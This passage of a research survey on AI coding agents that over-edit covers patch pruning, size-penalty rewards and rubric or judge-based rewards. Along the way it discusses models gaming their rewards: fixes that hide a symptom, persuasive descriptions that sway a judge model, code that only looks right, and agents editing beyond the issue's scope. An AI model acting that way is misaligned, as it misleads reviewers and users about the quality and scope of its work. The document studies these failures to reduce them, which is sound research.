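Tian and colleagues built RefUntangle on the judgments described earlier. RefactoringMiner finds the refactorings in a Java patch, and a language model decides whether each one is necessary and safe. A safe refactoring doesn't leave broken calls or mismatched types. The model keeps refactorings that are necessary and safe, marks those that are necessary but unsafe for repair, and marks the rest for removal. It then rewrites the patch accordingly.

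In one patch for Google's Gson library, GPT-4o, running in SWE-agent, correctly added a parameter called `nullSafe` but also replaced the top of the source file with an unrelated test class, so the project no longer compiled. RefactoringMiner reported the misplaced class as a "Move Class" refactoring. RefUntangle removed the class, restored the top of the file and kept the new parameter. The patch then compiled and passed every test.

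The share of flagged patches that compiled rose from 19.34% to 38.33%, averaged over two models. It rose from 19.75% to 29.62% with DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 18.92% to 47.03% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. With each model, six patches that had compiled no longer did. Only 6 of 476 patches with DeepSeek and 16 of 370 with Gemini went on to resolve the issue, an average of 2.79%.

Tian and colleagues tested RefUntangle only on patches that had not resolved the issue. Their results show that it can fix some failed patches, but not how often it would damage a working one, which is the main risk in cleaning up a patch before review. They also compared the rewritten patches only with the originals, so some of the gain may come from giving a second model a chance to correct the code. The models' judgments decide what gets deleted, and nobody checked those judgments on a large scale.

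### Wanted behaviour that visible tests miss

Suppose the issue in the date example requires `None` whenever the input is blank. The agent handles both an empty string and a string of spaces, but writes a test only for the empty string. A pruning tool reverts the code for spaces and leaves it out because all the visible tests still pass. If a hidden benchmark test uses a string of spaces, the patch fails. In a real project, nobody may notice the bug until a user submits a form with a space in the date field.

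Most of the mistaken removals that Goel and colleagues found were of this kind. The project's existing tests are an especially poor guide on their own, because they passed before the bug was fixed, so they can't detect a missing fix. In the date example, a tool that used only those tests would remove three of the four units and keep whichever it reached last, which could be the log line.

The removal procedure works well when it has a good check. Goel and colleagues ran it with their strict check, which uses the hidden tests and the developer's patch, and it removed 2,703 of 2,717 unneeded units without breaking anything. This result is partly guaranteed because the same check graded it, but it also shows that unneeded units rarely depend on each other. A real project can't use this check because the developer's patch doesn't exist yet.

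Researchers met the same problem in debloating, which strips unused features out of finished programs. *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation* (2026) reports that test suites often miss subtle but important errors in the reduced programs. Most evaluations in that field also rely on test cases, so they can miss the same errors. Tools that analyse the code without running it were safer, but they often kept some code from every function that should have been removed.

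Having the agent write more tests would help only partly, because the tests also protect code that nobody asked for. If the agent adds an unnecessary type check and a test for it, the check survives pruning. In a simulation by Goel and colleagues that covered all 6,724 patches, agents' tests kept 617 of the 2,717 unneeded units.

A tool could avoid some of the damage by suggesting units for the reviewer to remove instead of deleting them itself. Test-based pruning has 46.3% precision, so slightly more than half of its suggestions would be wrong, but the reviewer could reject those.

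## Rewarding small diffs in training

A tool that prunes a finished patch has to infer which code the developers want. Training could instead teach the model not to write unneeded code. In short functions, a reward that penalizes excess edits makes repairs much smaller without lowering the pass rate. There seems to be no published experiment that tries this with an agent working on whole projects.

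### A reward that subtracts excess edits

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on 4,141 programs that they had damaged automatically, with one to ten bugs in each. The model wrote 16 repairs for every program, and a script scored each repair:

reward = 0.1 − excess edit distance, if the repair passes the tests

reward = −0.2, if it fails

This is how the formula scores the four attempts used earlier to illustrate a test-only reward:

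| Attempt | Excess edit distance | Tests | Reward | Reward minus group average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.02 | Pass | 0.08 | +0.185 |
| B | 0.10 | Pass | 0.00 | +0.105 |
| C | 0.40 | Pass | −0.30 | −0.195 |
| D | n/a | Fail | −0.20 | −0.095 |

Under the test-only reward, A, B and C all scored +0.25. Under this reward, training encourages A and B, and discourages C about twice as strongly as it discourages the attempt that failed.

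Zhu and colleagues point out that any passing repair with an excess above 0.3 scores below a failure. Five frontier models produced 8,195 passing repairs on the expanded set of damaged functions, and 2,036 of them (25%) had an excess above 0.3.

It's debatable whether a working repair should ever score below a broken one. The researchers introduced the bugs in these tasks themselves, so a small repair always exists and a large rewrite is nearly always avoidable. Tests also catch a failed repair, while unnecessary changes in a working one are left for a reviewer. But some large repairs are legitimate alternatives (about 18% of the clear cases in the audit described earlier), and the formula penalizes those too. And if the model can fix a bug only with a large rewrite, training pushes it to give up and return the function unchanged, when most users would rather have the rewrite.

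The experiment shows no sign of this, since the trained model passed slightly more often than one trained on test results alone. I would still be wary of using the same numbers on harder bugs. A larger bonus for passing would remove the problem. Excess can't exceed 1, so with a bonus of 0.8 instead of 0.1, no passing repair could score below −0.2. But size would then count for less relative to passing.

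### What the size term adds

Zhu and colleagues also trained the model with parts of the reward missing or changed. They tested each version on 400 programs with kinds of bug that it hadn't met in training, such as `break` in place of `continue`:

| Reward | Repairs that pass | Excess edit distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 73.5% | 0.189 |
| Edit size only | 77.5% | 0.070 |
| Edit size and added branching | 77.0% | 0.151 |
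| Correctness and edit size | 78.2% | 0.050 |

Adding the size term to the reward cut excess edits by almost three quarters compared with rewarding correctness alone. A penalty on added branching and nesting made things worse, probably because that measure is too coarse for small bugs.

The high pass rate from rewarding small edits alone looks surprising, because the smallest possible edit is to return the buggy function unchanged. That reward presumably still penalized failures in some way. Zhu and colleagues attribute the high pass rate to how they built the tasks, in which correct repairs are also small.

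The model's excess before training would show whether correctness-only training made over-editing worse or left it unchanged, but the only published figure comes from a repeat of the experiment with exactly one bug per program. In that repeat, the untrained model passed 74.5% of the time with an excess of 0.089, and training with the full reward changed these to 75.3% and 0.024. The repeat didn't include a correctness-only run. The model trained with the full reward had about twice as much excess in the main experiment as in the repeat. If the same was true of the untrained model, its excess in the main experiment would have been roughly 0.19, practically the same as after correctness-only training. This crude estimate gives no reason to think that correctness-only training made this model over-edit more.

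### Four training methods compared

Reinforcement learning is an expensive way to teach a habit, so Zhu and colleagues compared it with three alternatives:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the known repairs.
- Rejection sampling has the model write eight repairs per program, then trains it to imitate the three passing ones closest to the known repair.
- Direct preference optimization also starts from eight repairs, and trains the model to prefer the closest passing one to the most distant.

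The last column below gives the score on LiveCodeBench, a set of general programming problems, where the untrained model scored 32.6%:

| Method | Familiar bug types, pass | New bug types, pass | New bug types, excess | LiveCodeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Rejection sampling | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Preference optimization | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
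| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning fixed nearly all the familiar types of bugs but fewer than half of the new ones, so it seems to have learned to undo particular kinds of damage. It produced very little excess editing, but this was measured only on repairs that still passed. Preference optimization handled new types of bugs as well as reinforcement learning did, but with nearly twice the excess editing and some loss of general ability.

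Reinforcement learning used 16 samples per program while the alternatives used eight or none, which could have given it an unfair advantage. With eight samples, it still passed 76.3% of the time and had an excess of only 0.030. To explain its advantage, Zhu and colleagues cite other research suggesting that a model forgets less when it trains on its own current output than when it imitates fixed examples.

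The same reward worked almost as well when training froze the model's own weights and adjusted only a small set of added ones. With the largest added set, the pass rate was 79.7% and the excess was 0.051. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that minimal editing is a preference rather than a new skill. The effect of prompting is consistent with that, since adding ten words to the prompt had already cut the excess of much larger models by a third.

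The effect also carried over to Java. The researchers tested the models on single-method bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects. Training reduced the 4-billion-parameter model's excess from 0.114 to 0.060, while its pass rate went from 7.4% to 7.0%. A 14-billion-parameter model's excess fell from 0.105 to 0.074, and its pass rate went from 14.9% to 14.5%. Because the models repaired so few bugs, the comparison rests on a small number of presumably easy cases.

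### PRepair: penalizing size only when the model can already fix the bug

Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, use a gentler reward. A working repair always scores above a failure, and the formula doesn't need a known repair. It measures edit cost as the number of changed lines divided by the number of lines in the buggy program. Failing repairs score 0. Passing ones score 1 unless the model already repairs the bug in a large enough share of its attempts. In that case they lose some of their reward:

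reward = 1 − β × σ((edit cost − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation)

The mean and standard deviation are those of the passing repairs in the same group, β sets the strength of the penalty, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose attempts A, B and C pass with edit costs of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.40, and D fails. In the setting with the highest pass rate, the penalty applies only if at least 80% of attempts pass. Here only 75% do, so A, B and C all score 1. Ke and colleagues also tried a threshold of 50% with a β of 0.2, which gives scores of about 0.94, 0.92, 0.84 and 0. C is still above the group average of 0.68, so training makes it more likely, though by less than A. The penalty discourages large repairs mainly when nearly every attempt passes and size is the main remaining difference. The standard form of this training method also divides scores by their spread within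 the group, which would explain why a β of just 0.05 was enough to change the model's behaviour.

For training data, the model damages correct programs itself. It writes 32 broken versions of each program, and the researchers keep the four that differ most from each other, minus any that still pass the tests. Ke and colleagues did this for Python and for Verilog, a language for designing chips. "Small" in this table means that the repair passes and has an edit cost no higher than the known fix:

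| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Python, pass | Python, small | Verilog, pass | Verilog, small |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Prompt asking for minimal changes | 87.2% | 66.5% | 57.1% | 38.0% |
| Trained on correctness only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Trained with the size penalty | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

Test-only training can make over-editing much worse, as the before-and-after measurement in the third row shows. The edit cost climbed above 0.6 during training. This supports the strong form of the claim about test-only rewards, at least for small models and single functions. The large edits weren't necessary, because the model trained with the penalty passed just as often. It may be easier for a small model to solve a problem afresh from its description than to locate the bug, and a reward for correctness doesn't favor locating the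 bug.

In one of the Python bugs, a function rounds halves toward zero when it should round them away from zero, so −14.5 becomes −14 instead of −15. The model trained with the size penalty fixed it by swapping the rounding functions on two lines. The model trained on correctness alone replaced the whole function body with shorter, neater code that still rounds −14.5 to −14.

The penalty can be too strong. With the 80% threshold, raising β from 0.05 to 0.25 lowered both the Python pass rate, from 91.2% to 88.8%, and the share of small repairs. At β = 0.05, the choice of threshold hardly mattered. After training with the penalty, a 3-billion-parameter model was also less likely to solve a Python bug in at least one of ten attempts (81.1%, down from 86.5%), perhaps because its attempts had become more alike.

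### PAFT and AdaPatcher: smaller edits without a reward

Other researchers get smaller repairs by changing what the model imitates or prefers. *PAFT* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) adapts supervised fine-tuning. It aligns the buggy and fixed versions of each program and gives double weight to the tokens that appear in both, so training penalizes errors in copying unchanged code more than errors in the fix. It also trains the model to predict the prompt as well as the answer, and starts with the shortest fixes. The data are 1,535 pairs of buggy and corrected programs, ranging from beginners' exercises to contest problems.

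Fixing one bug in Defects4J requires changing `break` to `continue`. Before fine-tuning, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B rewrote the surrounding condition and failed the tests. After ordinary fine-tuning, it fixed the bug but also added a check for missing values, while after PAFT it changed only the one word.

AdaPatcher, the system in *Less is More* (2025), uses one model to mark suspected buggy lines and another to rewrite the program. Preference training teaches the second model to make small changes. Each training example pairs two correct solutions, and the preferred one keeps more of the original lines.

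Yang and colleagues compared these methods on Defects4J, using the same 6.7-billion-parameter model:

| Method | Bugs repaired at the first attempt | Median characters changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 5.8% | 113 |
| Prompt asking for minimal changes | 8.3% | 104.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 6.1% | 73.5 |
| AdaPatcher | 5.9% | 61 |
| PAFT | 10.1% | 42 |

The last column covers only the bugs that each method repaired, so the sets of bugs differ. PAFT still did better than the others on both measures, but AdaPatcher kept a slightly larger share of lines intact.

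Zhu and colleagues tested AdaPatcher's kind of preference training on their own data. It reached a pass rate of 71.8% and an excess of 0.064, both worse than the results from reinforcement learning. They didn't have the records of program runs that AdaPatcher uses to mark buggy lines, so the complete system might do better.

PAFT succeeded, whereas supervised fine-tuning collapsed on new bug types in the other experiment, probably because the training data differed. Zhu and colleagues made their training bugs with a short list of mechanical changes, and a model can memorize how to reverse those. PAFT's bugs were more varied. But Yang and colleagues didn't check whether their training harmed the models' general coding ability.

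Putting too much weight on copying also hurts results. When the copied tokens counted four times instead of twice, the share of bugs repaired fell to 8.2% and the average edit grew by about a third, apparently because the model learned too little about the fix.

In the same study, three annotators chose the more reasonable of two working patches for each of 50 bugs. In pairs where the measures of size ranked the patches differently, edit distance in characters still predicted the annotators' choices well, but the number of changed lines or tokens did hardly better than chance. This matters for designing a size penalty, which might well use changed lines because they are the easiest thing to count in a diff.

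### Whole projects

All of these methods train a model to rewrite code it is given, rather than an agent that explores a project, runs commands and submits a patch. Two surveys, *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) and *Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering* (2026), describe rewards for passing tests, resembling the developer's patch, finding the right files and making progress at intermediate steps. Neither mentions a penalty for patch size in its discussion of rewards for resolving issues, although rewarding resemblance to the developer's patch limits size indirectly.

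*Socratic-SWE* (2026), for example, uses a detailed reward with no term for diff size. The reward is the sum of a bonus for passing every test, the share of failing tests that the patch fixes, and the share of previously passing tests that still pass. Companies may be penalizing large diffs when they train their agents without saying so publicly.

The closest published work is RECAP, the patch-shortening model from Luo and colleagues, which isn't itself an agent. They chose preference training over reinforcement learning because it uses less compute, since the model doesn't have to generate new attempts during training.

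Luo and colleagues also tried AdaPatcher and PRepair on SWE-bench Verified, in place of the patch-writing step of four existing systems:

| System | Tasks resolved: original / AdaPatcher / PRepair | Lines changed relative to developers: original / AdaPatcher / PRepair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agentless | 254 / 204 / 205 | +18% / +17% / +19% |
| SWE-agent | 333 / 271 / 255 | +691% / +221% / +462% |
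| Moatless | 354 / 265 / 252 | +133% / +85% / +67% |
| OpenHands | 359 / 276 / 264 | +127% / +100% / +74% |

The substitutes lost between 19% and 29% of the resolved tasks. This doesn't show that rewarding small edits reduces correctness, because AdaPatcher and PRepair rely on small models, which had to write each patch from scratch, while the original systems used much stronger models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. In most cases the substitutes' patches were shorter than those of the original systems, but they were still longer than developers' patches. A preference for small edits learned on single functions evidently doesn't guarantee small patches in a project.

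Training an agent with the reward from Zhu and colleagues would require changing how the reward measures size. Adding 25 tokens of input checking to a 100-token function raises the excess by about 0.2. In a file of 10,000 tokens, the same addition raises it by only 0.0025, which would hardly affect training.

Real bugs also lack a known minimal repair. The developer's patch could serve as the reference, although it often contains unrelated work. All attempts at one bug share the same reference, so subtracting its size from theirs raises every passing score equally and leaves their order unchanged. The subtraction matters only when passing repairs are compared with failures. Without it, a perfect repair for a bug that requires rewriting 40% of a function would score 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, which is worse than failing. PRepair's reward avoids this because it compares passing repairs only with each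 other.

Neither reward can correct a fault that all the attempts share. If every attempt at the date bug passes and adds the same type check, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing. This could be a serious limitation for models that make the same mistakes in nearly every attempt.

The agent will also edit code in unfamiliar styles. *CROCODIL* (Zhong et al., 2026) found that models make more and larger edits to another model's code than to their own, and reduced this with a two-term reward. Training for small edits should therefore probably include code by many authors.

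### How a size penalty could backfire

Researchers have observed some of the possible side effects, while others remain hypothetical:

| Side effect | Observed so far? |
| --- | --- |
| Fewer repairs pass | Yes, when PRepair's penalty was too strong |
| The model cuts code that the fix needs | Yes, in RECAP after its first phase of training, which used imitation and no size penalty |
| Fixes hide the symptom | No |
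| The agent stops writing useful tests | Not as a result of a size penalty |
| The agent copies code instead of sharing it | Not as a result of a size penalty |

The results in the last three rows are only slightly reassuring because the experiments used short functions and fixed tests, so the models had no test files to neglect and little code to duplicate.

Symptom fixes could have appeared, but nobody seems to have looked for them. In the date example, replacing the error with `return None` is shorter than the developer's fix, so its excess is negative. Under the formula from Zhu and colleagues, a passing repair with negative excess receives a reward above 0.1, so the model gets extra reward for a repair shorter than the reference. After supervised fine-tuning, 21.3% of the model's correct repairs of new bug types were shorter than the known repair. Some may be clever, but others may have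 left one of several injected bugs in place because no test detects it. Treating negative excess as zero would remove the extra reward, but a symptom fix would still score as well as a proper one.

In a real project, a penalty on the size of the whole patch would most obviously discourage agents from writing tests, useful or not, because tests make up most of their extra edits on SWE-bench Verified. The penalty could exclude test files but still count scratch scripts, so that an agent would get a higher reward for deleting `reproduce_bug.py` before it submits.

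Duplication is harder to exclude, because copying a check usually takes fewer edits than moving it into a shared helper and updating both callers. A reward for small diffs would therefore usually favour the copy.

### Pruning the examples a model learns from

Many coding models learn partly by imitating successful trajectories, including any surplus edits. Goel and colleagues suggest that, before this training, a script could remove every unit of code that the tests don't need. Chai and colleagues propose something similar in their work on precise debugging. Neither group has tested the idea on an agent.

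If task tests were the only check, the script would often remove too much, because those tests classify a third of developers' own code units as unneeded. A model trained on the results might learn to leave out behaviour that people want. Deletions can also make the trajectory inconsistent, for example if the script deletes the type check in `parse_date` but a later step shows the agent running a test for it. The script would then have to rerun the later steps or drop them.

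In training, the developer's patch already exists, which is an advantage over pruning a patch for a real user. The script could therefore use the stricter check, which keeps behaviour that the developer's version shares.

The same check could also serve as a reward, with a deduction for each unneeded unit rather than for each extra line, so that long but necessary fixes would not be penalised. The main obstacle is computing time. Agents' patches for SWE-bench Verified contain about 2.3 code units on average, so checking each unit would more than triple the number of test runs per attempt, not counting any behavioural probes. Longer tasks like those in DeepSWE, where an average patch has about 28 units of all kinds, would take far more computing time.

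## Rewarding what a reviewer would accept

A reviewer looks at much more than the size of a patch, so a reviewer-style reward tries to score the whole patch. The score can come from a comparison with the change that developers merged, a model's grade against a rubric, a judge trained on past merge decisions, or a record of whether users keep the edit. Each can detect some excess that tests miss, but no published experiment seems to have trained an agent with such a reward and counted its unneeded edits before and after training.

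### Likeness to the merged patch

A reward based on similarity to the patch that developers merged needs only that patch, the issue and the code. In one design from early 2025, the model writes its own patch and a script compares its text with the merged one. Output in the wrong format scores −1, and a valid patch scores higher the more closely it matches. The code doesn't have to run, so almost any merged pull request can serve as training data, even one without tests.

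A simple measure of likeness is 2M/T, where M is the number of changed lines that the two patches share and T is the total number of changed lines in both. This is how it scores four attempts at the date bug, which the developer fixed by adding two lines:

| Attempt | Lines changed | Lines shared | Likeness | Correct? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer's fix | 2 | 2 | 4/4 = 1.00 | Yes |
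| The same fix plus eight lines of input checks | 10 | 2 | 4/12 = 0.33 | Yes |
| The final error replaced with `return None` | 2 | 1 | 2/4 = 0.50 | No |
| A correct fix in different words | 2 | 0 | 0/4 = 0.00 | Yes |

The input checks lower the score sharply, though the task tests would not penalize them. But the attempt that hides the symptom scores higher than the padded fix, and a good alternative scores zero. Comparing characters instead of lines would give the alternative some credit. Adding tests to the reward would penalize the attempt that hides the symptom only if a test covers mistyped dates.

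The developer's patch may also contain unrelated work. If the developer had changed eight other lines while fixing the date bug, the clean two-line fix would score 0.33, and training would favour attempts that guessed at the unrelated changes. A project's maintainers may not consider its merged patch the best answer either. For *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and audits often found subtle edge cases in the merged version.

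A model could also raise its likeness score without getting better at engineering. It could add whatever usually accompanies a fix in that project, such as a changelog entry, whether or not the fix needs one. If its pretraining data included the project's later history, it could reproduce the developer's patch from memory.

RECAP provides the closest evidence that a preference for developers' patches makes patches smaller. But it only shortens finished patches, so its results don't show how the same preference would affect an agent.

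### Rubrics scored by a model

A rubric lists requirements for one task in plain language, and a judge model checks whether the patch meets each one. The rubric can include requirements that are hard to test, such as using the project's existing date helper instead of writing another.

*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) has an agent examine the repository and write the rubric, then uses the resulting scores to choose among candidate patches. The scores agreed well with human-written tests and reference patches, and they also exposed failures that the available tests may not catch. But some of the generated requirements were redundant or too specific, so a good patch could fail them. The paper leaves training with rubrics to future work. One difficulty it lists is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure.

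A rubric can also encourage over-editing, because most requirements call for something to be present. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted items, one of which is about staying in scope. A tidy patch meets that item and six others, so it scores 0.7. A bulky patch that adds input validation, a longer error message and more documentation fails the scope item but meets eight others, so it scores 0.8 and training favours it. If failing the scope item reduces the whole score to zero, the tidy patch scores higher.

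The judge makes mistakes too. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic judges with people on 2,464 rubric items. With Gemini 3 Flash, the paper's own judge reached an F1 score of 0.864 and the best existing judge reached 0.852. F1 combines the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of actual positives it finds, and a perfect score is 1. The tasks were in investment banking, so the figures are only a rough guide to code review.

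Small error rates add up when a patch has to meet every requirement. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of the requirements that a patch meets, and its errors are independent, a patch that meets all ten of its requirements will still fail about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Training would then push the model away from many good patches.

### How FrontierCode grades a patch

FrontierCode is the most detailed public attempt to turn a maintainer's standards into a score. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes the grading method, which version 2.0 largely keeps. A maintainer divides the requirements for a task into blockers, which a patch must meet to be merged, and non-blockers, such as readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the rubric items it meets.

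Blockers can include limits on scope, so a correct patch can score zero because it changed too much. Several of the checks concern excess directly. The last column is hypothetical:

| Check | Excess it can catch | Possible way around it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lists of files the patch may, may not or must delete or change | A stray `reproduce_bug.py` | Put the surplus code in an allowed file |
| Limits on changed lines, net growth or number of files | A huge refactoring | Stay just under the limit |
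| A model checks that edits stay in one place, such as a function | Clean-up of neighbouring code | Add needless guards inside that function |
| The agent's tests must fail on the original code | Tests that would have passed before the fix | Import a new function, so that the test fails for a trivial reason |
| A model reviews the diff for quality | Needless abstractions | Add comments that make them sound necessary |

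Size limits are imprecise because they have to allow for tests and for valid solutions the maintainer didn't think of. A two-line fix with 30 lines of unrequested validation would pass a 40-line limit. The file list is stricter, and it easily catches a forgotten script if the harness includes new files in the patch.

Lu and colleagues check each task for loopholes before they use it. The task's author tries to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference to make sure the rubric accepts it. Devin looks for further ways to cheat. The author must also write four solutions that score at different points between 0 and 100%. The developers spend more than 40 hours on each task, which would be hard to repeat for the thousands of tasks used in training.

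One task asks the agent to add a helper called `LOG_WARNING()` and use it for every warning in a project. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the helper for the first line of a multi-line warning and wrote the remaining lines straight to the error stream. The printed output is the same today, so a test of it would miss the problem. But if someone later changes where the helper sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new place. This fails a blocker, so the patch scores zero. It's debatable whether every maintainer would refuse to merge the patch over this, given how many already-merged patches METR's maintainers turned down.

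#### Thoroughness and small diffs

FrontierCode 2.0, released on October 27, 2026, has 43% more blockers and larger tasks than its predecessors. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing every instance of a bug even if the prompt mentions only one.

Suppose `parse_time` fails on an empty string in the same way as `parse_date`, but the issue mentions only dates. An agent that fixes both has done more than the issue asks. Tests for `parse_date` would pass without the second fix, and a penalty on diff size would discourage it, but a thoroughness item in a rubric would require it. I think most maintainers would want both fixes, since otherwise they would get a second bug report. A patch can therefore score well on FrontierCode without being small, and a model trained towards such rubrics might learn to look for more things to change.

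#### The latest scores

Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), published on November 24, compares eight models. Terminal-Bench, the other benchmark in this table, consists of command-line tasks with detailed instructions:

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | Terminal-Bench 4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.3 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 46.2 | 65.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 43.8 | 61.5 |
| SWE-2.1 | 41.3 | 50.0 |
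| Grok 4.7 | 28.9 | 38.8 |
| Muse Wonder | 25.3 | 47.0 |
| SWE-2 | 24.1 | 24.2 |
| Kimi K3.1 | 19.9 | 59.7 |

A patch that clears every blocker can still lose points for non-blockers, so a score of 47.3 means that at least 47.3% of the patches, and probably more, clear every blocker. The score is therefore not the percentage of patches that maintainers would merge.

Small differences between models mean little. Opus 5.5 scored 45.5 in October and 47.3 in November, a larger change than its lead over Gemini. Revisions to the benchmark can shift scores much more. In June, Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks of version 1.0. A month later it scored 46.5% on the corresponding set in version 1.1, although other settings may have changed too.

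Kimi K3.1 nearly matches GPT-6.2 Sol on Terminal-Bench but gets less than half its score on FrontierCode, so the two benchmarks measure partly different abilities. The difference could equally come from scope, code quality, thoroughness or the ability to work from a short prompt. Lu and colleagues don't give separate results for scope, and there seems to be no published count of the patches that failed only because they changed too much.

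### Learned judges and users' acceptance

Training a judge on merge decisions would avoid the work of writing rubrics. The judge would learn from thousands of past pull requests which patches get merged, then score new ones. It could also learn a project's unwritten conventions, including how much refactoring its maintainers tolerate in a bug fix.

Merge decisions, however, are poor labels for whether a patch contains unrequested changes. They often depend on factors such as whether the patch duplicates other work or whether the reviewer trusts the author, and only weakly on the patch's size. A judge trained on them would learn a weak preference for small patches and would also learn to score patches largely by who sent them.

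Controlled reviews like those in METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) give cleaner labels, but 296 reviews from three projects are far too few to train a general judge.

A model trained to review code could also act as the judge. OpenAI found that a GPT-5 reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole repository and run code, and that special training improved it further. Repository access is important for judging a guard like the type check in `parse_date`, because the function's callers don't appear in the diff. But OpenAI trained its reviewer to make fewer incorrect comments, and a reviewer that avoids doubtful complaints may let a harmless but useless check pass. The agent could also learn to influence the judge, for instance by writing a confident pull request description or a comment that a guard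 is required for compatibility.

Data on whether users accept edits is much more plentiful, because a code editor can record whether someone keeps a suggestion. Suppose an accepted edit scores +1, a rejected one −1, and no edit 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average score for making an edit is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. The model then gains from editing only when p is above 50%, so leaving the code alone can be the best choice. A reward based only on tests gives no credit for leaving the code alone, because an empty patch always fails.

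Rewarding accepted edits works best for short suggestions that the user reads in full. People may accept a patch to ten files after a quick look, and a single click approves the fix, the unneeded guards and a leftover script together. Recording whether the code is still there a week later would help, but a leftover file that nobody noticed would still be there too. A model could also raise its acceptance rate by sticking to easy edits, or by writing code that looks right at a glance.

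### What the makers report

Since at least May 2025, OpenAI has aimed to train coding models to write code that reviewers would accept. In an addendum to a system card (the safety document that accompanies a model), OpenAI (2025) reports that it trained codex-1, the model behind its first cloud coding agent, with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks so that its code "closely mirrors human style and PR preferences". OpenAI also trained the model to run tests until they pass. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* describes the same aim. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team*, a summary of an interview with the team, adds that the model had to learn developers' taste, including proper pull request descriptions, matching code style and comprehensive tests.

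These are statements of purpose, and they don't specify whether the reward was a rubric, a learned judge or something else. There also seems to be no published count of changed lines or leftover files for both codex-1 and o3, the model it was built from. One of the stated goals, comprehensive tests, would make patches longer. Later OpenAI models have mixed records on over-editing, so they don't show whether training for these goals reduces it.

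Cognition gives more detail. Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-1.7*, write that the principles they developed for FrontierCode now inform training as well. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives the next model's reward:

R = S − λC

S is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it doesn't, C is the attempt's cost, and λ sets how strongly cost counts at a given effort level. If the checks behind S include scope limits like FrontierCode's, an oversized patch can lose the whole reward. If they are only tests, then only the cost term discourages excess, and it does so weakly. For example, if 600 of an attempt's 50,000 tokens are needless validation, leaving it out saves about 1% of the tokens. The cost term also slightly discourages tidying up, because deleting a scratch file takes another step.

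Cognition's models did improve on FrontierCode, but they improved on other coding benchmarks too:

| Models compared | Gain on FrontierCode, in points | Gain on other benchmarks, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.7 Code and SWE-1.7, which Cognition trained from a K2.7 base | 12.2 (version 1.1) | Terminal-Bench 2.1: 8.8; SWE-Bench Multilingual: 4.3 |
| Kimi K3 and SWE-2, which Cognition trained from it | 5.8 (version 1.1) | Terminal-Bench 2.1: 4.5; DeepSWE 1.1: 4.5 |
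| SWE-2 and SWE-2.1, both trained from Kimi K3 | 17.2 (version 2.0) | Terminal-Bench 4.1: 25.8 |

If training had mainly taught the models to satisfy reviewers, FrontierCode should have improved much more than the rest. The first row partly fits that, but the last row is evidence against it. Cognition attributes much of SWE-2.1's coding progress to work on general intelligence and long tasks.

At least the gains don't seem to come from fitting one version of the benchmark. SWE-2's score fell from 50.0% on version 1.1 to 23.9% on version 2.0, but Kimi K3's fell almost equally, from 44.2% to 17.7%, so SWE-2 kept its lead of about six points. Cognition also reports that SWE-2 at medium effort takes 58% fewer turns than SWE-1.7 and starts editing sooner, but neither result measures how much surplus code the agent submits.

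Cursor makes both a code editor and coding models, so it is well placed to learn from the edits that users keep. Its Composer 2.5 scored 25.6% on FrontierCode 1.1 in Pan and colleagues' comparison, below Kimi K2.7 Code at 30.1%. A competitor made that comparison, and the scores measure overall quality, not whether Cursor's training made unneeded edits rarer.

### An experiment that would isolate the effect

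To find out, someone would have to train copies of one model on the same tasks, in the same harness and with the same number of attempts, changing only the reward:

| Copy | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| A | Task tests |
| B | Task tests and likeness to the developer's patch |
| C | Task tests and a rubric without scope items |
| D | Task tests and the same rubric with scope items as blockers |
| E | Task tests and a penalty on edit size |

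Comparing A with C would show whether a general preference for good code reduces excess. Comparing C with D would show what an explicit scope rule adds, and E would show whether a reviewer-style reward does anything that a simple count of edits can't.

The researchers would test the original model and all five copies on projects that none of them had trained on. They would measure the resolve rate and necessity precision under the stricter check, count code lines and test lines separately, and list new files before the harness removes any. They would also plant bugs to check whether a smaller patch had lost useful tests. Some tasks should contain a second instance of the bug, like the one in `parse_time`, to show whether a copy had learned to ignore problems the issue doesn't name.

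Maintainers who didn't write the rubrics would then review a sample of the patches without knowing which copy wrote them. The judge model used in training shouldn't take part in the evaluation, because copies C and D will have learned to produce whatever it scores highly, including patches it scores highly by mistake.
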